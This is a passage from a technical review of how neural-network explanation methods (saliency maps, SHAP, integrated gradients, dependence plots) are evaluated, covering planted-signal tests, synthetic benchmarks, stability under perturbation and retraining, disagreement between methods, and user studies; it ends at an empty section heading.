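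Their solution is to weaken the original link between pictures and labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then plant a signal that matches the new label. A network that ignores the signal can expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

When r = 0.5, the original picture gives no information about the label, so any accuracy well above 50% must come from the signal. The chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test labels correctly is less than 1 in 10^43.

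A network can also use the absence of a signal. Suppose one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom. The network may recognize the second class because the top is empty, and a correct map would then highlight an area with nothing in it. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area where a signal could appear. Their score is the share of the total attribution that falls in this region:

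Attr% = Σ_(i in region) |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|

where s_i is the attribution of pixel i. A map of random scores would give the region a share equal to its area.

Researchers trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species. The signal was a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened center, a stripe with shifted colors or a stripe of noisy pixels. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these, close to 100% of the attribution should have fallen on the region containing the signal. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when the region covered 40% of the picture, it received only 69% of SHAP's attribution on average. The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence, so a map may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction.

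The signal's share of the attribution should rise as a network learns to use it. Only SHAP with the watermark showed this clearly, and only that combination consistently improved as the signal became more visible. This improvement is of limited use because people most need help with signals they can't easily see.

Expecting a share of nearly 100% is a strict standard. If a region covers 5% of the picture and its average attribution per pixel is ten times that of the rest, its share is only 34%, yet it would stand out clearly on the map. High accuracy also shows only that changes to other pixels rarely alter the model's answer, not that they leave the class score constant. The low shares are therefore stronger evidence against reading attributions as exact proportions than against using a map to locate a watermark. But a SHAP share of 69% for a region that covers 40% of the picture is weak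 even by a looser standard.

With r above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the signal, and there is no single correct share. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley formula to calculate a range, dividing the accuracy between the two. For a perfect network, accuracy is 0.5 with neither source of information, 1 with the signal, and at most r with the bird alone. The Shapley value of the signal is then at least

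½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ · (1.5 − r)

The total gain over guessing is 0.5, so the signal's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 80% if r = 0.7. Many maps fell outside this range, including SHAP maps for signals other than the watermark. This isn't necessarily an error for SHAP, which divides up the network's output rather than its accuracy.

They ran a similar test on attention weights, using 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the articles to predict the labels. But over 11 training runs, the articles received only 10.3% of the attention on average, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The networks passed information between neighboring words before computing attention, so a word next to an article could carry the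 same clue. This explains the result, but it doesn't make attention weights reliable scores for individual words.

### Signals the user doesn't know about

An engineer who already suspects a watermark can look for it on the map, or remove it and run the network again. A map would be more useful if it revealed a signal that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimated the stage of a child's bone development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or named a dog's breed from photographs. They planted three signals, a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each in only one class.

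To check whether a network used a signal, the researchers added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as spurious if this moved more than 85% of the pictures into the signal's class, and as normal if every signal they tested moved fewer than 10%. Unlike accuracy on empty backgrounds, this test measures how the signal affects the classification of complete pictures.

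They then compared saliency maps by SSIM in several ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious network's map of a picture containing the signal with a mask of the signal. A high value means that the map finds it.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal networks' maps of a picture without the signal. A high value means that the maps give a user no warning.
- The false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map of a picture containing the signal with the spurious network's map. One version uses the mask of the signal instead. A high value means that the map suggests a fault the network doesn't have.

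The table gives the results for X-rays of hands, with the mask version of the false-alarm measure.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
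| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All four methods located the tag fairly well but the blur poorly. The blur result is in some doubt because the appendix also has a table with scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. A mask of the blurred area may also be the wrong standard, since a network could recognize the blur from the sharp outline of the hand against it.

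The false alarms are the most damaging result. For the photographs of dogs, the gradient map matched the mask of the tag better for a normal network (0.76) than for one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore almost no evidence that the network used it. Some of the highlighting may be correct, because a tag can change a normal network's score without changing its prediction. But a user could not tell from the map whether the tag had changed the prediction or only the score.

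The evidence on unknown signals is weaker. Adebayo and colleagues interpret the cause-for-concern values for the tag as a failure to warn the user. But values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ, except with guided backpropagation. The numbers don't include a comparison between two normal networks, which would show how much maps differ just because training started from different random weights.

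A study tested the practical question more directly by asking 200 people to rate whether a dog classifier was ready for use. Half of them were told that it might rely on a spurious signal. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only predictions. When the classifier did rely on a spurious signal, people without the warning gave it a median rating of 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation. The maps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The warning didn't change either median. Among warned participants, only TCAV led to rejection, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as the tag, so the user must first suggest the right concept.

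### What a trained classifier can find in the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps may contain information about unknown signals that people and SSIM both miss. They first tested the 2022 measures on made-up explanations for a network that told hearts from ovals. On the known-signal measure, perfect maps scored 1.000 and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, perfect maps scored 0.991 and noise maps scored 0.996. The scores on both measures are so close that they are nearly impossible to interpret.

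Their alternative replaces the user with a second network, which sees an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious model or a normal one. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models it hasn't seen before, so 0.5 means guessing. The idea comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits is

loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Real classifiers fell too far short of the ideal for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. The perfect maps scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

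For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The pictures came from dSprites, a collection of flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a collection of rendered solids. The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients. The "hardest pictures" belonged to other classes and didn't contain the signal.

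| Signal | dSprites, all pictures | dSprites, hardest pictures | 3dshapes, all pictures | 3dshapes, hardest pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even for pictures whose maps showed no clue that was obvious to a person. Learning the shortcut had evidently changed how the network responded to unrelated pictures.

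This is good evidence that the maps contain the information, but not that anyone could use them to find an unknown signal. The classifier learned from 140 models that the researchers had already labeled as spurious or normal for that same signal. An engineer who suspects a problem in one network has no such collection, and would need to know the signal already to build it. The classifier may also have detected some side effect of training on altered pictures rather than reliance on the signal. A useful control would be a third group of models trained on pictures with the same alteration in every class, so that the alteration doesn't predict the label.

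### Synthetic pictures

Other researchers generate the whole picture and so control everything in it. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses rendered scenes of 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain gray surface, paired with questions such as what color a certain object is. A correct saliency map highlights the object the question is about. Changing the question changes the correct map but not the picture, so a method can't succeed by highlighting everything visible.

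Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They measured what share of each map's attribution fell on the object, and what share of its highest-ranked pixels did. The positive-only version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored best, and guided backpropagation also did well. Grad-CAM and DeconvNet were by far the worst. Integrated gradients did well with a gray baseline but scored only 0.27 on both measures with the usual black one, probably because the gray background then receives attribution too.

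This ranking almost reverses that of the randomization tests, which guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP failed. The two results are compatible because Arras and colleagues test whether a map finds the right object, while the randomization tests and comparisons between classes test whether the map depends on the answer. A method can find the cube in question without showing why the network called it red and not blue. The ranking also depends on tuning. Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored highest on the simple questions, which a user without an answer key can't do. With the noise level its inventors recommend, SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower on the first measure.

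Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made the removal test fairer with cartoon birds of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a picture without a beak isn't unusual for the network. To test a map, they remove one part at a time and correlate the drop in the class score with the attribution that the part received:

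score = ½ + ½ · (average rank correlation)

A random map would score about 0.5. They also tested whether the highlighted parts are enough for the prediction and whether the map changes with the class. They applied all these tests to 24 combinations of network and method.

Among the methods that work on any network, integrated gradients did best on average, but the ranking changed from one network to another. All of these methods did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. All the methods were weakest on the correlation with the drop in score. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the maps usually find the important areas but don't reliably show how important each one is. This agrees with the low shares that Zhou and colleagues found.

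Removing parts one at a time could lower the score of a correct map. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so when one part is missing, the other four usually still identify the bird. Removing a part that the network uses may then change its output little, even if the map correctly marks that part as important.

### Importance rankings and dependence plots

Olden, Joy and Death (2004) published the classic comparison of feature importance methods, *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks using simulated data*. They simulated data in which they knew how strongly each feature was related to the outcome, trained networks on samples of it, and compared each method's ranking of the features with the true order. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights, a method that keeps the signs of the network's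 weights. The other methods, which included adding noise to the inputs and removing features step by step, averaged between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's method, which ignores the signs, came last, although ecologists used it more than any other.

The result is strong evidence against Garson's method but weaker evidence that the connection weights method is reliable in general. Connection weights can still give zero importance to a feature that the network uses only through its absolute value. The true order of importance also describes the simulated data rather than each trained network, so a method could score worse for correctly reporting that a network had learned the wrong order.

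Apley and Zhu's test of dependence plots on 50 small networks has the same limitation. A stricter test of partial dependence would add little, because the curve is by definition an average of the network's outputs. It is unclear whether this is the average the user needs.

### From planted signals to natural ones

A planted signal is usually strong, confined to one area and present in every picture of its class, while natural spurious features often aren't. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Traces of a scanner may be spread over the whole image, in which case nobody could draw a mask around them and a saliency map would have no obvious area to highlight.

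Success with planted signals is therefore weak evidence that a method will find natural ones. In Yona and Greenfeld's constructed tasks, even guided backpropagation highlighted the object the network had learned to use. Failure is stronger evidence against a method, because one that misses the only useful signal in a picture is unlikely to do better when the network combines many weaker signals. But it isn't conclusive, since a network trained on random labels may respond to the rest of the picture differently from a network that had something to learn there.

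Researchers who build these tests mostly accept less realism in exchange for a known answer. *AttributionLab* (2023), a fully synthetic test, acknowledges that its settings may look primitive next to real data but defends them as a laboratory for checking methods before use. Hesse and colleagues recommend combining synthetic tests with tests on natural images. Newer work, including the 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, still relies on synthetic data to provide the known answers.

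Zhou and colleagues suggest testing an explanation method before using it on a real network. The developer trains a similar network on the same kind of data, with a planted signal that the network is forced to use, and checks that the method finds the signal. A hospital worried about tags on its X-rays could plant such tags to test the method on the fault it is meant to catch. The 2022 results suggest also testing the method on a network that ignores the tags, to find out how often the method highlights them anyway.

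## Whether explanations stay the same when predictions do

Tests with planted signals need a specially trained network. An easier check is to make a change that doesn't affect the prediction and see whether the explanation stays the same. The change can be recoding the input, altering it slightly, retraining the network from a different random seed, or switching to another explanation method. If the explanation changes, that is a problem for anyone who has to act on it, but it doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong.

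### Shifting every pixel by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only the encoding of the pixels. They subtracted 1 from every value, so black became −1 instead of 0 and white became 0 instead of 1. A network can absorb any constant shift m in the biases of its first layer. If a neuron computes w·x + b, we replace its bias with b − w·m, and its total for the shifted input is

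w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

All later layers then receive the same numbers as before. The two networks have the same weights, gradients and predictions for every picture, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should give the same map for both. They call this requirement input invariance.

For f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), the shift changes the bias from −1 to 1. The input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0), and the output is 1 in both cases.

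| Method | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed, while gradient times input and a basic form of LRP failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method it averaged.

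Integrated gradients fails mostly because of its baseline. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the method compares the digit with a different image in each. Kindermans and colleagues also added a checkerboard pattern to every image, and then even the black baseline failed, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black one. If the baseline shifts along with the data, x − x′ stays the same and so do the attributions. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so its result always depends on what zero represents. This matters in practice because image software often subtracts the average color first, which makes zero a shade of gray.

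Normalizing the data to cancel the shift would fix many of the failures, but Kindermans and colleagues warn that it wouldn't cover every transformation. Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful to the network. Guided backpropagation passes because the two networks share their weights and activations, even though its maps barely depend on the class being explained.

### Small changes to the picture

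Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 units (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255). The predicted labels stayed the same, but for each of the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. People can also tamper with inputs, data or models to make an explanation misleading.

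The overlap understates how stable the maps look to a viewer. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas. The result is a good reason not to interpret single pixels, but a weaker reason not to use a map to find a region.

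The gradient changes because the network's slopes change. For a small change δ to the input,

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ H·δ

where S is the class score, ∇S its gradient and H the matrix of its second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient map never changes. In a ReLU network, the slopes are constant within a region and jump at its border. The network f returns 0 at (0.5, 0.49) and 0.01 at (0.51, 0.5), but its gradient jumps from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) change only from (0, 0) to about (0.005, 0.005), because they average the slope over the whole path. This may be why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

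Both gradients of f are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that their maps correctly describe the network's sensitivity at two different inputs, and that the network itself is fragile.

### Separating the method from the network

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that most stability scores don't separate these two sources of change. The scores compare the maps of inputs that are numerically close, but the network may process such inputs very differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies altered by random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of 0.06.

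They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network's score for the predicted class is also similar. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is

OSR(x) = average of ‖A(x) − A(x̃)‖ over inputs x̃ with |F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

where A is the map, F is the class score, and lower values mean a more stable method. To generate the similar inputs, they train a separate image generator for each picture.

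Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained and badly trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. On CIFAR-10, where the two networks were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate, an older stability score ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained network but fourth for the badly trained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. This supports the claim that the older score partly measures how well the network was trained.

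But OSR doesn't fully separate the method from the network either. The function max(x1, x2) returns 1 at both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The inputs are close and the outputs are equal, yet a faithful map has to change because the output depends on a different feature. *Rethinking Robustness* also allows the class score to differ by up to 5 in its examples, which is a loose standard of similarity. And unless attributions are first put on a common scale, dividing all of a method's scores by ten would improve its OSR tenfold.

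### Why stability alone proves nothing

An edge detector would do very well on all of these tests. Its output hardly changes when the picture hardly changes, and a constant shift in brightness doesn't affect it. Retraining the network doesn't change the map either, because an edge detector never uses the network. A blank map would be even more stable, with a perfect OSR of zero.

Real methods can be stable for similar reasons. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest score on a removal test of faithfulness. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but scored higher. The removal test has its own problems, but the result still shows that ranking methods by stability can't replace ranking them by faithfulness. A stability score is informative only for a method that other tests have already shown to depend on the network.

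### Changing the data or the model behind a curve

A dependence plot can change without any change to the network, because it averages the network's outputs over a dataset. Baniecki and colleagues give the example of a model that returns 1 if x1 and x2 have the same sign and 0 otherwise. At x1 = 1, the partial dependence is the share of rows in which x2 is positive. This share is 0.5 if x2 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and rises to 0.75 if x2 is spread evenly between −1 and 3.

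They prove a limit on how far such a change can move the curve:

|PD(x1; p) − PD(x1; p′)| ≤ 2B · TV(p, p′)

Here p and p′ are the old and new distributions of the other features, and B is the largest absolute value the output can take. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, TV is 0.5, so the limit is 1, while the curve moved by 0.25. For outputs between 0 and 1, we can halve the limit, because subtracting 0.5 from every output reduces B to 0.5 without changing the difference between the curves.

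The corresponding limit for accumulated local effects (ALE) is

|ALE(x1; p) − ALE(x1; p′)| ≤ 2L · (x1 − lowest x1) · max_z TV(p_z, p′_z)

where L bounds the network's slope and p_z is the distribution of the other features among rows with x1 = z. The limit grows from left to right because ALE adds up local effects, so errors can accumulate along the curve. These are worst cases, and they don't show that ALE is less stable than partial dependence on ordinary data.

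Baniecki and colleagues tested how data changes affect partial dependence curves for neural networks on credit, diabetes and synthetic data. They compared partial dependence only with the conditional plot, which uses just the rows with a similar x1. Partial dependence was more stable on average. For the synthetic data, it was often hard to change either curve much.

They also derive limits for a change from one model F to another, F′:

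| Curve | It can change by at most |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | the largest difference between F and F′ on any input |
| Conditional plot | the largest difference on inputs that can occur |
| ALE | the largest difference in slope on inputs that can occur, times the distance from the lowest x1 |

The networks f and g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1) make the same predictions on data where x1 always equals x2, so the table's limit for the conditional plot is zero and its curves for the two networks are identical. The partial dependence curves for x1 differ between the networks by up to 0.5, and so do the ALE curves. The conditional plot is the most stable of the three here because it can't distinguish a network that uses x2 from one that ignores it.

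In a second experiment, Baniecki and colleagues added noise to the weights of networks for six datasets, one layer at a time from the output down. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less than the other two, and the researchers concluded that ALE fails the weight randomization test. This is surprising because ALE uses the network's true slopes, but it may be because raising every prediction by the same amount moves a partial dependence curve and leaves the slopes unchanged. The ALE curves in these cases still changed, and the experiment added noise to the trained weights instead of replacing them. The result is therefore a reason to check ALE curves against those of a random network, but not strong evidence that they are unfaithful.

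### Retraining from a different seed

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. Caraker and colleagues prove that if features are correlated, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it places feature j above feature k whenever the model relies more on j.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model.
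- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature of every pair first. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

The proof assumes that, for two correlated features j and k, one model relies more on j and another relies more on k. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking uses the same order for both models. The ranking is therefore unfaithful to the model that relies more on the lower-ranked feature.

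Both models should exist by symmetry. If swapping x1 and x2 leaves the data distribution unchanged, swapping the two inputs of any network gives another that is equally accurate. For example, g relies only on x1, and its swapped version g′ = max(0, 2x2 − 1) relies only on x2, yet they agree on every row where x1 = x2. If the training procedure treats the inputs alike, it is as likely to produce a network that relies more on x1 as one that relies more on x2. Any fixed ranking of the two inputs by importance is then wrong for half of the networks, leaving aside ties.

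Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their proof is very short. They also stress that it isn't a criticism of SHAP, which can correctly describe each network. The opposite rankings for g and g′ are both true, but it is a mistake to treat the ranking from a single network as a fact about the data.

To measure how often feature rankings change between networks, researchers trained 20 neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per tumor and ranked the measurements by SHAP values. They counted a pair of measurements as unstable if its order flipped between networks more than 10% of the time.

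| Source of variation | Unstable pairs, out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrained neural networks | 380 (87%) |
| Retrained boosted trees | 162 (37%) |
| One neural network, SHAP repeated with 50 background rows | 47 (11%) |
| One neural network, SHAP repeated with 200 background rows | 18 (4%) |

The last two rows are a control, which shows that the randomness of the SHAP estimate itself is too small to explain the result. The tumor's worst perimeter and worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped order 40% of the time between networks and never in the control.

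Correlation can't explain all of the 87% of pairs that are unstable. The paper's groups of correlated features cover only 69% of the pairs, so at least 79 unstable pairs are outside them. Each run also used a different split into training and test rows. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test rows the same across runs of the boosted trees, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

Correlated features swap ranks only if they are also similarly important. In the boosted trees, average area and average concave points had a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time. In 32,581 records from the lender Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable.

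The evidence that the problem extends to language models is weaker. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five random seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order of 14.5% of neighboring word pairs, including "not" and "bad", was unstable. But attention isn't a reliable measure of a word's importance, so these flips may not reflect changes in what the models relied on.

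### Averaging over many networks

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training M models from different seeds, computing the mean absolute SHAP values for each, and averaging them. The variance of the average is 1/M of the variance for one model. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal scores, so the analyst reports a tie instead of an arbitrary order.

The cost is M times the training, and the paper recommends at least 25 models. Even that may not be enough for features that are almost equally important. For worst perimeter and worst area in the boosted trees, the flip rate was 45% with one model, 45% with averages of 10 and 30% with averages of 25. It was zero with 50, but there were only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 was presumably the same. The paper's own formula for limiting the flip rate to 5% is

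M ≥ 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. For this pair, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed.

Averaging also changes what the ranking explains. The mean absolute SHAP values are (0.281, 0) for g and (0, 0.281) for g′, and their average is about (0.141, 0.141). The average describes well what the training procedure tends to produce, but it is wrong for g, which ignores x2. A scientist looking for predictors of a disease may prefer the average, but a bank that has to explain a refusal needs the scores of the model that made the decision. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues with 25 boosted tree models, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one other model. Averaging makes the stated reason consistent, but that may not be the main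 reason for the decision by the bank's model.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can give different explanations even when the network, the data and the input are the same. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

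Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. One explanation of a loan decision might rank income (+), debt (−) and age (+), while another might rank income (+), age (+) and debt (+).

| Measure | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
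| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the ranks of chosen features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of chosen features in the same order | 2/3 |

They compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS, a tool used in US courts, would rate a defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, so two random rankings would score 0.71 on average.

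Disagreement was worse for text, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across pixels, while the correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 across larger segments. LIME and Kernel SHAP both hide segments and fit a linear model, so neither independently confirms the other.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. In the linear model 2x1 + x2 at the input (1, 5), the gradient ranks x1 first because the output is more sensitive to it. Gradient times input ranks x2 first because x2 adds 5 to the output and x1 adds only 2. Both rankings are correct, and a user who knows whether they want to measure sensitivity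 or contribution can choose between them.

Few people seem to choose this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. They most often said they chose a method because of its theory or how recent it was (33%), because its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or because they believed LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition tends to favor the explanation that seems more plausible, even if it doesn't faithfully describe the network.

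Participants also described how they handled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore represents only 12 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different explanation methods agree about it, to an adjustable degree. This could help if it produces a simpler network, since methods differ less when a model is nearly linear. But agreement, like stability, doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct, because two methods can share a fault. For example, guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule are both insensitive to the class.

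## Studies of users and of medical images

Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people. User studies measure whether people do a task better with an explanation than without one. Results vary with the task, and the size of the benefit depends on what the comparison group sees.

### Judging whether a prediction is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 laypeople to decide whether an image classifier had labeled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the predicted label and the network's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of the following:

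- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score as high as possible
- a map of the most eye-catching object, made without using the classifier
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that looked most similar to the network.

Each group had at least 30 people, and each person answered 30 scored questions.

| Shown with the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
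|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps or similar pictures did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score.

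The researchers deliberately chose a hard mix of pictures. The network had labeled a third of them correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to make the network mislabel them. Someone who saw equal numbers of each kind and always rejected the label would be right 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated the accuracy on ordinary pictures by weighting the answers according to how often each kind of picture occurs. On ImageNet, a rule that accepted every label with confidence above a fixed threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and the groups who saw maps beat the rule by about 6 to 8 percentage points. But one of those maps didn't depend on the classifier, so the benefit didn't necessarily come from learning anything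 about the network. On dog breeds, the rule was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw maps did worse than the rule, and only the group who saw similar pictures did better (82.9%).

In a follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0% and the six who used similar pictures averaged 76.7%. None of them worked without an explanation, so the follow-up doesn't show whether Grad-CAM helped or harmed.

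The evidence is more favorable for data other than images. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attributions helped people to judge movie reviews, detect fake reviews and predict low blood oxygen from tables of medical data. When people predicted house prices, attributions helped little and sometimes made them less accurate. Even when attributions improve people's accuracy, the improvement may have little to do with understanding the AI's predictions. One of the cited studies, by Bansal and colleagues, found that explanations of text predictions made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, agreeing with the AI more often is enough to raise the person's accuracy.

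### Belief in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how well explanations help people notice errors. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the class names so people couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

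Participants shown Grad-CAM maps believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones for birds, and 70.8% and 55.2% for ImageNet. If correct and wrong predictions were equally common, participants would judge 53% of the bird predictions and 58% of the ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust a model. The study only partly supports this conclusion because it had no group without explanations, and people might believe about two thirds of all predictions anyway. Such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, since the class names were hidden. The results do show that the maps helped participants very little in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

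In the second task, participants saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. For birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to chance (25%). Even maps that describe the network correctly could produce this result and be of little use for catching errors. Each map shows what supports the score of one class, and when a network mistakes one bird for another, the evidence for both may be equally convincing.

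*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking participants for detailed ratings, because people differ greatly in how they put numbers on vague concepts. This is less of a problem for the second task, which has a right answer.

Participants valued the explanations despite these results. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones.

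### Predicting what the network will do

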